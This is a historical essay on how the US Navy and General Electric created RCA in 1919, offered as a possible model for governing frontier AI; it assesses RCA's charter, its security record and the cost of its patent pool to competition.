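# The 1919 Radio Settlement as a Model for Governing Frontier AI

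## What was agreed about American radio in 1919?

General Electric, an electrical manufacturer, founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919, after US Navy officers had asked it not to sell a powerful radio transmitter to a British firm. The officers wanted the country's overseas radio in American hands, but Congress would not let the Navy run it in peacetime, so they looked for a company that could. RCA is an early example of a state-brokered private champion, a privately owned company that officials help to create or favour so that it serves a national purpose the state does not want to carry out itself. The case tests whether a government can get security in a strategic technology this way without operating it, and what the government gives up in competition and accountability. The same questions now arise over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems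 at a given time, which private companies build and governments increasingly depend on.

### Radio before the settlement

In 1919 radio was mostly a kind of telegraph. An operator keyed a message in Morse code, a transmitter sent it as radio waves, and another operator wrote it down at the far end. Ships used small sets to exchange messages with the shore and each other. A few very large stations sent telegrams across the oceans for governments, newspapers and merchants, competing with undersea cables.

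Britain dominated the international telegraph cables. When war broke out in 1914, it cut every cable that could be of use to Germany, and the Germans fell back on radio, according to *History of Radio to 1926* (Archer, 1938). American officers learned from this. Commander Stanford Hooper, who headed the Navy's radio division, wrote in *Radio Broadcast* (1922) that the Navy helped build a giant station in France so that the American army could still reach home if the enemy cut the Atlantic cables. He added that even uncut, those cables were soon carrying all the traffic they could hold.

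The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, or American Marconi, held most of the commercial radio business in the United States. The inventor Guglielmo Marconi had set it up in 1899 as an offshoot of his British company. In 1912 it bought a large competitor. According to The College of New Jersey's *RCA Timeline*, the purchase increased its coastal stations from five to more than sixty and its ship installations from five to 400, giving it a virtual monopoly. RCA, its successor, described American Marconi in *Why America Leads In Radio* (1924) as the dominant factor in the field and as a company that British interests had organised.

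When the United States entered the war in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson put radio under the Navy. Merrill, in *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*, counts 53 commercial stations that the Navy took over and 28 that it closed; by the end of the war it was involved in 111 of 127. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to keep them for good, and a bill of November 1918 would have made government control of radio permanent. Radio amateurs and Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, fought the bill. One congressman asked Daniels whether he wanted the kind of monopoly that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, was meant to prevent. On 16 January 1919 the congressional committee considering the bill voted unanimously to shelve it. The Navy had hurt its own case. White writes in *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* that it had quietly bought most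 of American Marconi's stations during the war and told Congress only afterwards. Congress ordered it to give them back.

The Navy now held a radio network under wartime powers that would lapse when peace came, and the obvious next operator was a company the Navy regarded as foreign. Hooper did not want the government in the commercial business. He wrote in Radio Broadcast that it was "obviously impracticable" for the state to exchange messages with commercial stations abroad as a business venture. An American company seemed to him the only logical answer.

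### The alternator and the Marconi offer

The affair centred on the Alexanderson alternator, a very fast electrical generator that Ernst Alexanderson had developed at General Electric. American power stations generate current at 60 cycles a second. By Merrill's figures, the 200-kilowatt alternator that General Electric installed at New Brunswick, New Jersey, produced current at 22,050 cycles a second. Current at that frequency can feed an aerial directly and send out a steady radio wave. Older spark transmitters sent bursts that spread over many frequencies. The alternator's nearest rival, the Poulsen arc, produced a continuous but broad wave and ran so hot that it needed water cooling. Merrill reports that a 50-kilowatt alternator outperformed an arc rated at twice the power.

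The New Brunswick machine carried most of the radio traffic to Europe for the rest of the war. In 1919 the alternator was the best way to send a message across an ocean, though vacuum tubes would make it obsolete within a few years.

British Marconi had known this for some time. Marconi himself had visited General Electric's works in May 1915 and reached a tentative deal for exclusive use of the machine, but the war stopped it. Hooper attributed the company's eagerness in 1919 to its having lived comfortably off its early patents and fallen behind in research. A competitor with General Electric's equipment could badly hurt its business and perhaps drive it out.

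Marconi's lawyer returned in March 1919. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) records an offer of $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters at $127,000 each, ten for the British company and fourteen for American Marconi. The Marconi side also wanted exclusive rights. General Electric preferred to supply the machines for a royalty, and Owen D. Young, its vice-president and chief lawyer, later remembered asking for a charge on every word sent. The Marconi negotiators refused and offered another $1 million instead.

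The order was tempting because General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and had no other large buyer in sight. The armistice had ended its military sales, and Archer writes that the company would soon have had to dismiss many of its skilled workers.

### Two days in April

On 29 March 1919 Young disclosed the proposed sale in a letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was Acting Secretary of the Navy while Daniels was in Europe. Roosevelt replied on 4 April, asking the company to confer with the Navy before it reached any final agreement and inviting its officials to Washington for 11 April.

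Two officers, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, did not wait that long. Bullard had become Director of Naval Communications on 31 March, an odd choice for a department whose chief still wanted state ownership. According to Howeth, Bullard had told Daniels in Paris that he did not believe in a government radio monopoly and would rather have another posting than argue for one, and Daniels had excused him. On 3 April Hooper briefed Bullard about the alternators. On 7 April they met Young in New York, and on 8 April they met him again with the company's president and other senior officials.

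Archer points out that the Navy had no right to interfere with a legitimate business deal, so Bullard could only try to persuade the directors. Bullard argued that the sale would "fix in British hands a substantial monopoly of world communication", and he appealed to them as patriots. They agreed in principle but objected that no American radio company could afford the machines, and that General Electric's shareholders could rightly complain if it turned away a willing customer. They added that a refusal might achieve nothing, since the company did not control the Poulsen arc and the British could buy that instead.

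The directors nevertheless voted to break off the talks. Their chairman, Charles Coffin, then said the company had no other customers for the alternator and asked what it should do with the machine.

The sources disagree about when the plan for a new radio company emerged. Hooper, in Radio Broadcast, writes that on 7 April the Navy proposed that General Electric enter the radio business itself, and that the company agreed to absorb American Marconi if it could obtain the British shares. Archer also places the idea at the April conference and credits Bullard with it. Howeth writes that the meeting produced no plan, and that Young came to Washington a few days later to ask what he should do with his alternators. In all three accounts, the alternator sale was in trouble before anyone had settled on a new company, and the new company solved a commercial problem for General Electric by giving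 it a radio operator that would buy its alternators.

Hooper's later praise of Young for acting "totally regardless of financial considerations" seems too generous. According to the College of New Jersey's chronology, Nally had proposed a joint monopoly between General Electric and American Marconi as early as June 1915, so the business case for combining the two predated the Navy's appeal. The Navy changed who would own the combined business. General Electric did take a risk in April 1919 by giving up a firm order before it had a replacement, but it was not acting against its own interests for long.

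### What did President Wilson have to do with it?

In the best-known version of the story, President Wilson gave the order. Young told Archer in February 1937 that Bullard had walked into his office and said he had just come from Paris at Wilson's direction. By this account, Wilson had concluded that a country's influence would depend on shipping, petroleum and communications. Britain led in shipping and the United States in petroleum. Britain also had the cables, but radio gave the Americans a chance to catch up in communications. Wilson had supposedly been struck by how far radio had carried his Fourteen Points, the peace terms he announced in January 1918.

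In June 1938 Young gave Archer a somewhat different account. In this version, Bullard took Young aside during a lull on 8 April and told him of Wilson's wishes as a state secret, which the President could not acknowledge for diplomatic reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the previous year's account, in which Bullard arrived with Hooper and explained the President's thinking at length.

Both accounts date from some eighteen years or more after the event. Nobody publicly examined Wilson's part until a Senate hearing in 1929, and Howeth notes that Wilson and Bullard were both dead by then. At the hearing, Rear Admiral Cary Grayson, who had been Wilson's doctor, recalled that on a morning drive in Paris in 1919 the President had asked to be reminded to contact the Navy Department or Bullard, because he had an important message for Young about American rights in radio. Grayson could not say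 which month it was and knew nothing more about the message.

The earlier accounts fit this story poorly. In his 1922 article, Hooper describes explaining the whole situation to Bullard on 3 April, without mentioning Wilson. Bullard wrote in 1923 that he had learned of the sale a few days after taking up his post and had tried at once to prevent it. In the passage that Archer quotes, he does not claim that the president ordered him to. Young told the editors of *Radio Broadcast* in 1922 that Hooper had the original idea and persistently pushed for it.

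Archer, who admired Young and had little motive to discredit the story, concluded that Bullard "may have exaggerated a bit". Howeth is more inclined to believe in secret instructions. He notes that Bullard and Wilson were staying at the same Paris hotel in March 1919, and that an adviser had given Wilson a long paper on world communications in February. This evidence is circumstantial, and memories were unreliable even over short periods. Only three years later, Hooper wrote that a company he had helped to start was founded on 7 April 1920, almost six months after the actual date.

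Wilson probably did say something in Paris about protecting American radio. Nobody can now establish whether he told Bullard to stop the sale or whether Bullard, to impress a wavering board, presented a passing remark as an instruction. The answer has limited bearing on how to judge the arrangement, because a presidential order, if there was one, bound neither Wilson's own Secretary of the Navy nor Congress, as General Electric found out within two months.

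### The charter that Daniels would not sign

Young did not think a radio operating company could succeed without a government charter authorising a monopoly, and Bullard and Hooper agreed to help him get one. A naval officer and Albert Davis, General Electric's patent attorney, had a complete draft of the terms by 30 May 1919. Roosevelt followed the work and approved of it.

Howeth gives its main provisions. If General Electric asked, the Navy Department would urge Congress to grant the new corporation an American monopoly of low-frequency radio, which long-distance stations used. The government and General Electric would sign cross-licences allowing each to use the other's patents. The Navy would help the company obtain other patents and licences. A high-ranking naval officer would sit in on board meetings to protect the government's interests. The planners also expected the corporation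 to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers, so that there would be competition in equipment even if there was none in overseas messages.

The Navy could only promise to ask Congress for the monopoly, because it could not grant one itself. Congress had just shelved a proposal to give the Navy its own radio monopoly.

Daniels had sent word from Europe that nothing should happen until he got home. Howeth writes that Daniels returned around the end of May and met the company soon afterwards. Archer dates the meeting to 25 May, which would put it before the draft was finished. The two historians agree on most of what Daniels said. He told the company that he saw value in the plan and had full authority to sign it, but that it appeared to create a monopoly and he wanted to consult colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress first. He also repeated that he believed in government ownership,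 though he doubted that he could persuade Congress.

Young argued that a single American radio company would not have the dangerous powers of a trust, because it would compete with the British cable monopoly for every message. Daniels was half convinced, in Archer's telling. He sent Young to see Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an influential voice on foreign affairs, who liked the plan. Daniels also said that he would try once more for state ownership and accept Young's company as a necessary evil if he failed.

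A later summary in Radio Broadcast of the Federal Trade Commission's findings mentions only Daniels's wish for government ownership as the reason the plan fell through. The two motives are compatible, since someone who wanted the state to hold a monopoly could reasonably be unwilling to give one to General Electric on his own authority.

General Electric's directors decided to go ahead without waiting for the government's approval. Young told Daniels that the company was opening talks with American Marconi, and that the new corporation's by-laws would keep control in American hands and provide for a Navy representative.

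Daniels had declined to endorse a monopoly, but he did the company a substantial favour by temporarily protecting one. He promised that the Federal Telegraph Company, which made the Poulsen arc, would not be permitted to build arc transmitters for commercial use until he had reached a final decision on the charter. Howeth found this promise in a letter that Davis wrote on 30 June 1919. It dealt with the directors' objection in April that a competing machine was on the market, but no law backed it and it was not publicly announced.

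### Buying out the British

General Electric knew how to build radio equipment but had no experience running a radio service. American Marconi had the operators, large stations and foreign contacts needed to run one. In late April, Hooper told Nally of American Marconi that the Navy meant to remove foreign control from American international communications, and that he did not blame the company's American directors. On 12 May, Young invited American Marconi to join the venture. The American directors were willing if the British parent company would sell.

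Nally and Davis sailed for England in June, and the talks took two months. The Americans could not point to a statute that required a sale, but Howeth writes that the British directors agreed partly because they believed Congress might forbid foreign control of radio stations on American soil. The Navy also still controlled American Marconi's large stations. On 5 September 1919 the British company sold General Electric 364,826 shares in American Marconi. Merrill puts the price at $3.5 million.

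In October, American Marconi's president wrote to the remaining shareholders that government officials had a "very strong and irremovable objection" to the British holding, and that the company could not carry out its overseas plans while the British company kept its shares.

The figures Archer reprints suggest that the British held about 18 percent of American Marconi's stock, although Hooper believed they owned the major portion. Archer quotes a *New York Times* report that gave the company's capital as $10 million in $5 shares, which makes two million shares, and the British held 364,826. Howeth still calls these the controlling shares, and he may well be right, because a single block of 18 percent can control a company whose other shareholders are scattered, especially when its owner also supplies the patents and the foreign connections.

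### What RCA's articles contained

General Electric incorporated RCA in Delaware on 17 October 1919. On 20 November RCA took over American Marconi's business and staff. According to one historian of the company, the only difference for American Marconi's employees was the name on the pay check. Young became chairman and Nally president, and the first board had four directors from each side.

Howeth picks out three of the articles of incorporation as being of interest to the government:

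- Only a citizen of the United States could be a director or officer.
- Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, and their shares had to carry the words "Foreign Share Certificate" on their face.
- The government could take part in the administration of the company's affairs to the extent that the directors voted advisable.

The ownership limit looks weaker than it sounds when compared with the British stake, since a foreign company with 18 percent of RCA would have been within the rule. The ban on foreign directors and officers gave some further protection. So did General Electric's two million common shares, as many as RCA set aside for all of American Marconi's shareholders.

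The article on government participation was weaker still, because it left the decision to the board. Under a by-law, the corporation "may permit" a government representative to present and discuss the state's views, but he had no vote. RCA did use the provision promptly. On 3 January 1920 Nally invited President Wilson to name someone, and on 14 January Wilson approved Bullard, who attended most of the meetings. Nally's letter also gave a practical reason for the offer. Naval experts had drafted a bill for a Senate subcommittee that would have exempted companies from certain restrictions if their by-laws let a naval officer attend their meetings, and RCA was preparing in case it became law.

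The draft charter and the company that came into being differed on nearly every point that would have bound either side.

| Matter | Draft charter, May 1919 | RCA as founded |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | The Navy would urge Congress to grant one in low-frequency radio | No grant, and no promise to seek one |
| Naval officer at board meetings | A term of the agreement | At the directors' discretion |
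| Patents | Cross-licences between the government and General Electric | No such exchange; RCA later asked for the Navy's patents and refused to license its own in return |
| Other manufacturers | The planners expected free licensing to reputable firms | No duty to license anyone |

No statute created RCA or defined its purpose, and no signed contract with the Navy backed it. Its articles were commitments that a private company had written for itself, so the government had nothing to enforce if RCA disappointed it. The company was exposed too, because its founders had wanted a legal monopoly but got a commercial one that any later administration could attack. For the moment, though, exclusive access to the alternator and American Marconi's stations gave RCA what Howeth calls a virtual monopoly of long-distance radio from the United States. Patent agreements with other large firms in 1920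 and 1921 widened its reach.

The 1919 settlement had four elements, some more secure than others. Private ownership was the most secure, because Congress did not want government ownership. The limits on foreign ownership were in RCA's articles of incorporation, which shareholders can ordinarily amend. The government representative attended board meetings at the directors' invitation. The monopoly rested on patents, stations, the best transmitter of the day and the encouragement of officials, but they never granted it by law.

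## Did RCA make American communications more secure?

RCA's main achievement for American security was opening American-owned radio circuits across the Atlantic and the Pacific in 1920. It did less well on the Navy's other aims. Naval officers had four aims in 1919: to keep the alternator from the Marconi companies, to bring the large stations on American soil under American control, to give the country overseas connections that did not depend on British cables, and to secure equipment for the Navy itself. The government could have achieved some of these without RCA, and RCA hindered its efforts to secure equipment for the Navy.

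### Keeping the alternator from Marconi

The Navy stopped the April 1919 sale that would have given British Marconi exclusive rights to General Electric's alternator, but the company seems to have got the machine anyway. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985), a history of early American radio technology, prints a photograph of twin 200-kilowatt alternators at the Marconi station at Carnarvon in Wales. They were almost certainly made by General Electric, since it had built that size for New Brunswick.

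Exclusive rights were still worth blocking. Marconi's companies had built their business on spark transmitters and had no powerful continuous-wave machine of their own. One of their engineers admitted in 1915 that they had to get alternators or get out of business. With exclusive rights to General Electric's alternators, they could have caught up and kept the equipment from any rival. General Electric might have refused such terms on its own, because its patent attorney had advised against exclusivity in 1915. But Aitken judges that a contract was very likely by early 1919, and it was the Navy that ended the talks.

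General Electric's directors had pointed out that the alternator was not the only way to produce a continuous wave. In 1918 the government had bought the Federal Telegraph Company's arc patents, which kept them from the Marconi companies. Aitken thinks it a considerable overstatement to say that this denied Marconi the technology. British Marconi had acquired rights to the basic Poulsen patent in 1914 but had not used them. Cyril Elwell, the engineer who brought the arc to America, had been in Britain since 1913, selling his skills to anyone who would pay. He built a 100-kilowatt arc for the Royal Navy in 1914 and a station at Rome in 1916 that could reach the United States. Alternators were harder to copy, because General Electric's advantage lay more in design and manufacturing skill than in patents. Refusing to sell alternators was therefore a better barrier than holding patents, though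 it would probably last only a few years.

The alternator's lead lasted only about seven years after the Navy intervened, and Marconi's company, which the Navy had tried to hold back, did much to end it. Engineers had assumed that long-distance radio required very long waves, enormous aerials and ever more power. In the 1920s Marconi showed that short waves could cross oceans using far less power, by reflecting off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. His company opened its first short-wave link for the British Empire, to Canada, in October 1926. After that there was little reason to build a new ocean circuit around an alternator.

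### American stations and foreign partners

The settlement met the Navy's second aim. On 1 March 1920 the government returned the wartime stations to private hands, and RCA began transatlantic service the same day. A few years later, Radio Broadcast quoted the Federal Trade Commission's finding that RCA controlled every high-power station in the country except the government's.

American ownership added little security in wartime. Sobel (1986), a historian of RCA, notes that the radio law of 1912 already let the President operate or close stations in time of war or public peril, and Wilson had done so in 1917. Ownership mattered more in peace, or while the country was neutral, when American owners spared the government from having to improvise against foreign control. It had needed to do so with a German station at Sayville on Long Island, whose nominal owner was an American corporation.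 According to Aitken, the Attorney General advised that the 1912 law gave officials no authority to refuse a licence to an eligible applicant, even one under German control. The Secretary of Commerce got round this only because the owners had replaced the transmitter, which let him treat Sayville as a new station.

The overseas circuits are harder to judge. RCA signed its first traffic agreement (a contract to exchange messages and share the charges) with British Marconi before the end of 1919, within weeks of taking over American Marconi. It soon opened circuits with Japan and Norway under agreements that American Marconi had already made with their governments. RCA then added the European continent. Howeth dates its agreement with Poland to 1 August 1921, the last of those with the German government and companies to 22 October, and one with two French companies to 26 October. Hooper was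 in France at the time, and at the State Department's urging he helped persuade the French authorities that they had to deal with RCA if they wanted a transatlantic circuit.

The continental agreements did more for American security than the British one because of how Britain had handled the cables. A government can read or delay a cable's messages if it has authority over the place where the cable comes ashore, even if it doesn't own the cable. At the Paris peace conference, the British Foreign Secretary, Arthur Balfour, said that Britain had captured one transatlantic cable from Germany and that American companies owned or leased the other thirteen. Even so, Newcomb Carlton of Western Union, the American telegraph company, told senators that its British landing licence obliged it to hand over its messages. British naval intelligence collected the sacks of messages every day, kept them overnight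 in an Admiralty warehouse and returned them in the morning. The British had assured Carlton that the sacks were not opened.

American merchants also complained that the British were delaying their cables or showing them to British competitors. Many Americans firmly believed this, though Aitken thinks conclusive proof was perhaps hard to obtain. Walter Rogers, Wilson's adviser on communications, pointed out that a promise not to read the messages would not have been enough, because a rival could profit just from knowing that two firms were in touch.

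By this standard, RCA's circuit to Britain had the same weakness as a cable because its far end stood on British soil. The direct circuits to Germany and France bypassed London, and no navy could cut them with a grapnel. This addressed the Navy's wartime worry about losing the Atlantic cables. But anyone with a suitable receiver could listen to a radio message. Wilson made this point at the peace conference and thought cables were more private. RCA made American messages harder to stop, but their secrecy depended on codes.

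It did not make overseas radio a very large business. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), by the federal agency that regulates American radio, gives revenues though not numbers of messages:

| Year | RCA's transoceanic revenue | RCA's gross sales of radio equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | $2,138,626 | $1,468,920 |
| 1922 | roughly $3 million (worked out from the FCC's comparison with sales) | $11,280,489 |
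| 1924 | not given | about $50 million |
| 1929–32 | about $4.25 million a year | not given |

Overseas revenue roughly doubled in a decade, respectable growth for a new service competing with established cables. Without message counts, these figures can't show how much traffic moved from cables to radio. They do show how quickly RCA's business changed. By 1924 the strategic service the Navy had wanted probably brought in less than a tenth as much as selling radios to the public, a market that hardly existed when the officers met General Electric.

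### The South American consortium

South America was a test of whether RCA could keep foreign powers from dominating a region that mattered to Washington. American policy had already caused delays there. In 1917 American Marconi, British Marconi and Federal Telegraph had formed the Pan-American Wireless Telegraph and Telephone Company to open circuits to the continent, with the consent of the State and Navy Departments. Daniels then turned against the plan because he wanted government stations. After the war, his promise to protect General Electric from the arc also kept Federal from building transmitters for Pan-American. When RCA inherited American Marconi's share, no circuit was working, and French and German companies had obtained concessions in Argentina.

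Young took the problem to Hooper. Each country had too little traffic to support more than one station, so competing to build them would have wasted money and might have left the Americans with nothing. Hooper and Bullard proposed a single company for all the firms that held concessions, and the Navy approved. In October 1921 RCA, British Marconi, the French Compagnie Générale de Télégraphie Sans Fil and Germany's Telefunken formed a consortium.

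The four were equal partners, and each appointed two directors. The chairman, an American who was supposed to be neutral, could veto any decision he thought unfair to a minority of the partners. Howeth concludes that through this veto RCA "actually gained control of the consortium".

Calling the South American arrangement "American control" overstates RCA's power. RCA had two of the eight partners' seats, so the three foreign companies could outvote it six to two. The American chairman's veto gave RCA good protection against such a vote, assuming he sympathised with his own country's company. But neither he nor RCA could use the veto to make the others build a station or spend money, and on paper it protected a British or German minority just as well. The arrangement did keep RCA from being shut out of South America, which was a good result for a newcomer.

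It also put RCA in business with the company whose influence the Navy had spent 1919 trying to remove. In a connected agreement RCA gained the American use of the French company's patents, and it had also exchanged licences with the Germans. None of this necessarily made American communications less safe in peacetime, since a circuit needs a partner at the other end. But the Navy, which had just approved the consortium, soon had second thoughts. In December 1921, during a dispute over Young's wish to try the same thing in China, the Secretary of the Navy argued that in any international pool the most aggressive government of the moment would gain at the others' expense, an objection that applied equally to the consortium. He added that security in war mattered most.

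### Equipment for the Navy

The Navy had a patent problem after the war. During the war, manufacturers could use one another's inventions for government orders, and a patent owner's only remedy was to claim damages from the United States. That freedom ended with the war, and nobody owned enough patents to build a complete modern radio system alone.

The government held more than 140 radio patents, including those on the Poulsen arc and others confiscated from German owners. It would license them to any American company that licensed its own patents in return. RCA asked for the government's patents but refused to license its own. Howeth reports that the matter went no further, so the Navy got no patent licenses from the company it had helped to create.

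The Navy got better terms from one of RCA's competitors. Westinghouse, General Electric's great rival in electrical equipment, had set up the International Radio Telegraph Company in 1920 to enter the overseas radio business. On 5 August 1920, that company signed the patent exchange that RCA would not sign. This gave the government an unchallengeable right to heterodyne reception, which mixes the incoming wave with a locally produced one to make an audible tone. When Westinghouse bought more patents that autumn, including Edwin Armstrong's feedback circuit for receivers, the Navy obtained rights to those too. Westinghouse joined RCA in June 1921, so the Navy made its best patent deal during the year or so when RCA had a serious rival.

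RCA compromised in April 1922, when its directors agreed to license companies that made equipment for the government, provided that nobody used it to carry paid messages. By then Hooper had already complained to Young that RCA's staff were trying to dictate the details of the Navy's equipment. He wrote in January 1921 that cooperation had been better before RCA existed. Hooper was the officer who had pushed hardest for the company, so his criticism is strong evidence that it failed at this aim.

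### How real was the British threat?

*How the Government Created RCA*, a Reason magazine article that compares the affair with Washington's pressure on Chinese-owned TikTok, quotes Aitken's view that American fears of a Marconi monopoly and of British imperialism "were, if not baseless, at least exaggerated". Aitken argues that Britain's economy was in bad shape, the Marconi network no longer had a formidable technical lead, and the company got on less well with the British government than Americans assumed.

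The economic point seems right. Aitken argues that American negotiators in Paris were reacting to Britain as it had been before 1914, and that they underestimated how hard it would be for Britain to re-equip its industries, find markets for them and rebuild its foreign investments. But even with a weaker economy, Britain could still read the telegrams that passed through it.

The technical point partly supports the Navy. Marconi's companies were behind only because they lacked General Electric's machine, and they were trying to buy exclusive use of it. If General Electric had agreed, the American lead that makes the Navy's fear look exaggerated would have shrunk or disappeared.

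There is good evidence that relations between Marconi and the British government were cool. The company saw itself as running a worldwide system rather than serving British policy. When Britain started its long-delayed chain of imperial radio stations after the war, Elwell, not Marconi, was to design and build the first two. The British and American Marconi companies did not always act together either. A General Electric manager wrote in 1917 that they behaved like "competitors rather than allies".

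This matters less than it seems, though. Western Union was an American company with no loyalty to Britain, and it still handed over its messages because a British licence required it to. If the British government could compel Western Union, it could also compel Marconi on British soil, however poor their relations were. The danger came from British jurisdiction over the stations and landing points that American traffic had to use, and changing the owner of a station in New Jersey did not alter that jurisdiction.

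The Navy also had older grievances against Marconi. According to Sobel, it tried to buy twenty Marconi sets around the turn of the century, but the company insisted that they not communicate with stations of any other make, which no navy could accept. That condition served Marconi's monopoly more than British interests, and the Navy meanwhile bought German equipment in large quantities. Officers were right to worry about depending on a single foreign supplier with exclusive rights, but they had much weaker grounds for treating Marconi as an arm of the British state.

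### Could the government have done it another way?

If the Navy had let the sale go ahead, most of the alternators would have gone to American Marconi and been installed in the United States. The company already had partners in Britain, Norway and Japan, so the country would probably have had those three circuits at about the same time without RCA. But the sale would also have given Marconi exclusive rights, leaving any later American rival without the best transmitter. The Navy could have asked General Electric to sell the machines without those rights. Judging by the alternators at Carnarvon, that is close to what happened, but Marconi might have rejected such an offer in 1919, and American Marconi would still have had its British parent.

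Navy operation was more practical than Hooper and its other opponents claimed. The Navy took over Sayville in July 1915 and ran a paid service to the German station at Nauen. The service earned almost $1 million in 1916, according to Aitken. RCA's whole transoceanic business earned only a little more than twice as much in 1921, after several years of inflation. Conditions at Sayville were unusual, however, because Germany had lost its cables and had few other ways to reach America. The Navy also had its own long-distance stations, from Virginia and the Panama Canal Zone to Hawaii and the Philippines.

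A Navy network would have met three of the four aims, and it could have served routes that lost money. It would not have stopped General Electric from selling alternators abroad. The plan failed because Congress did not want it. Aitken suggests that Daniels might have won something smaller, such as naval control of the coastal stations, but he wanted the whole system.

A law limiting foreign ownership would have been the simplest way to protect the stations, and would have protected them more completely than RCA did. The 20 percent limit in RCA's articles bound only RCA. Young complained to the Secretary of the Navy in December 1921 that Congress had still not stopped foreign interests from setting up stations in the United States. The prospect of such a law had helped persuade British Marconi to sell in 1919, and the Radio Act of 1927 eventually applied a similar one-fifth limit to every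 licence holder. The law would have needed careful drafting, because a one-fifth cap alone would not have prohibited the British stake in American Marconi. Someone would also still have had to find the money, buy the alternators and negotiate with foreign telegraph companies.

RCA was most useful for that last job. A statute alone could have put the stations under American control, and the Navy could have kept circuits to Europe open if Congress had let it. The Navy's patents needed a firmer bargain with whoever wanted the government's help. But without new legislation, only an American company with capital and trained staff could have bought out the British and signed up Germany, Poland and France within two years. Some of RCA's advantage abroad also came from help that Washington had refused its predecessor, American Marconi. In 1915 American Marconi twice asked the State Department to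 support its plans for South America, and the department refused because of the company's foreign ties.

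## What did RCA cost in competition?

The best argument for RCA's patent pool is that in 1919 nobody could lawfully build a modern radio system alone. Howeth quotes Owen Young telling a Senate committee ten years later that several large companies held radio patents but "nobody had patents enough to make a system". Young was then defending RCA against charges of monopoly, so this account served his interests, but the Navy had reached the same view before RCA had to answer such charges. Maclaurin's 1949 history, *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, cites a 1919 naval investigation which found that no company making radio sets for the Navy held enough basic patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's.

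The companies therefore needed some kind of agreement. The one they made went well beyond what they needed to end the stalemate, and the extra terms did most of the harm to competition.

### The blockage over the vacuum tube

The stalemate was worst over the three-element vacuum tube, or triode. John Ambrose Fleming, a British engineer, had patented a tube with only two elements, a heated filament that gives off electrons and a metal plate that collects them. The American inventor Lee de Forest put a third element between them. A small voltage on this third element controls a much larger current, so the tube can amplify a faint signal.

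American Marconi owned Fleming's patent, and AT&T, the national telephone company, had bought de Forest's. Neither could sell a triode without the other's consent. General Electric and AT&T were also fighting over a high-vacuum version, in a case that lasted until 1931, when the Supreme Court held that there had been no invention. During the war, government suppliers could ignore these patent disputes. After the war, in January 1920, the acting head of the Navy's engineering bureau asked General Electric and AT&T for an immediate remedy, and on 1 July they signed a cross-licence.

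The companies in RCA's patent pool had good reason to avoid the courts. Four inventors claimed the feedback circuit, which returns part of a tube's output to its input to amplify the signal again. The fight between two of them, de Forest and Edwin Armstrong, lasted about twenty years, and the trade magazine *Electronics* put its cost at several million dollars. The pool held both men's patents by 1921, so its members could build feedback receivers while the fight continued.

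A single licence could also be cheaper than many. Around 1927, *Radio Broadcast* warned that a manufacturer who took a licence under every patent anyone claimed would double the price of a radio set.

### What the partners agreed

RCA reached its agreements with the main patent owners in less than two years.

| Company | Joined | Main patents it brought | Its part of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
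| General Electric | October 1919 | Alternator, high-vacuum tube, tuned circuits | 60 percent of manufacture |
| AT&T | July 1920 | De Forest's triode and feedback circuit | Telephone service by wire, and by radio linked to it |
| United Fruit | March 1921 | Crystal detectors, through a company it part-owned | Limited licences |
| Westinghouse | June 1921 | Heterodyne reception, Armstrong's circuits | 40 percent of manufacture |

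RCA was to sell equipment and run the overseas circuits, but not manufacture. General Electric and Westinghouse would split RCA's orders in a fixed ratio instead of competing for them. AT&T paid $2.5 million for RCA shares. Young wanted competition in the industry to be "orderly and stabilized".

RCA ended up with rights to more than 2,000 patents, and the partners also promised each other rights to their future ones. A patent lasted seventeen years, but General Electric's and Westinghouse's agreements with RCA ran until 1945. The partners could therefore keep excluding outsiders long after the patents behind the original stalemate had expired.

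When a defendant accused RCA's partners of conspiring to control the industry, a federal court noted that a patent is a lawful monopoly (*Radio Corporation of America v. United Radio & Electric Corporation*, 1926). The economic effect of combining patents depends on whether they are needed together or are alternatives to each other. Nobody could make a triode without both Fleming's patent and de Forest's, so combining them made a product possible, but combining patents on rival solutions to the same problem takes a choice away from the buyer.

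RCA's pool contained both complementary and competing patents. Schuette's *Independent Radio Manufacturers Start Battle* (1927) named three receiver circuits in the pool as competing inventions. Schuette was the paid spokesman for RCA's smaller rivals, but he seems right on this point. Before June 1921, Westinghouse owned Armstrong's circuits and General Electric had its own. If both companies had been able to license the triode, they could have sold competing receivers.

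### Tubes for RCA's customers only

For more than two years from July 1920, General Electric was the only company that could legally make triodes for public sale. RCA sold them, but it refused to supply rival radio operators, and it refused shipowners who did not buy or lease its equipment or pay for its maintenance service. This surprised the naval officers who had encouraged the agreement. Hooper wrote to Young in January 1921 that RCA's staff had gone back to an old Marconi plan for a complete chain of coastal stations. He said they meant to pay for it from a monopoly on ship installations, which the restrictions on tubes would give them.

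Hooper's explanation is convincing because RCA was giving up sales. He thought the company would earn more by selling tubes to everyone than it would lose to competitors in the shipping trade.

In April 1922 RCA's directors relaxed the ban. The magazine *World Wide Wireless* reported that RCA had responded to "the call of humanitarianism". Shipowners and rival companies could now have tubes and sets, but only for messages to or from ships and aircraft. For their shore stations, the rivals could lease transmitters of up to 2 kilowatts, a hundredth of the New Brunswick alternator's power, if they paid a royalty based on the business they did with them. If anyone refused these conditions and kept using its patents, RCA would warn them and then sue.

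The Independent Wireless Telegraph Company did refuse. Fleming's patent expired on 7 November 1922, and de Forest, who had kept the right to sell triodes to amateurs, began making them again. Independent bought its tubes from him. RCA sued Independent in April 1923, but the case stalled at first because de Forest would not join as a plaintiff.

Maclaurin's sales figures give a rough idea of what the monopoly had cost buyers. The average price of a tube fell by more than half, from $6.00 in 1922 to $2.67 in 1923, while sales rose from one million to 4.5 million. Some of the price drop must have come from larger production runs, but new competition probably contributed too, since 1923 was the first full year after the patent expired.

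### The boom that RCA could not supply

RCA's founders had planned a telegraph company. In November 1920 Westinghouse opened KDKA, a Pittsburgh station that broadcast to the public. Americans then bought 100,000 home radios in 1922, 550,000 in 1923 and 1.5 million in 1924.

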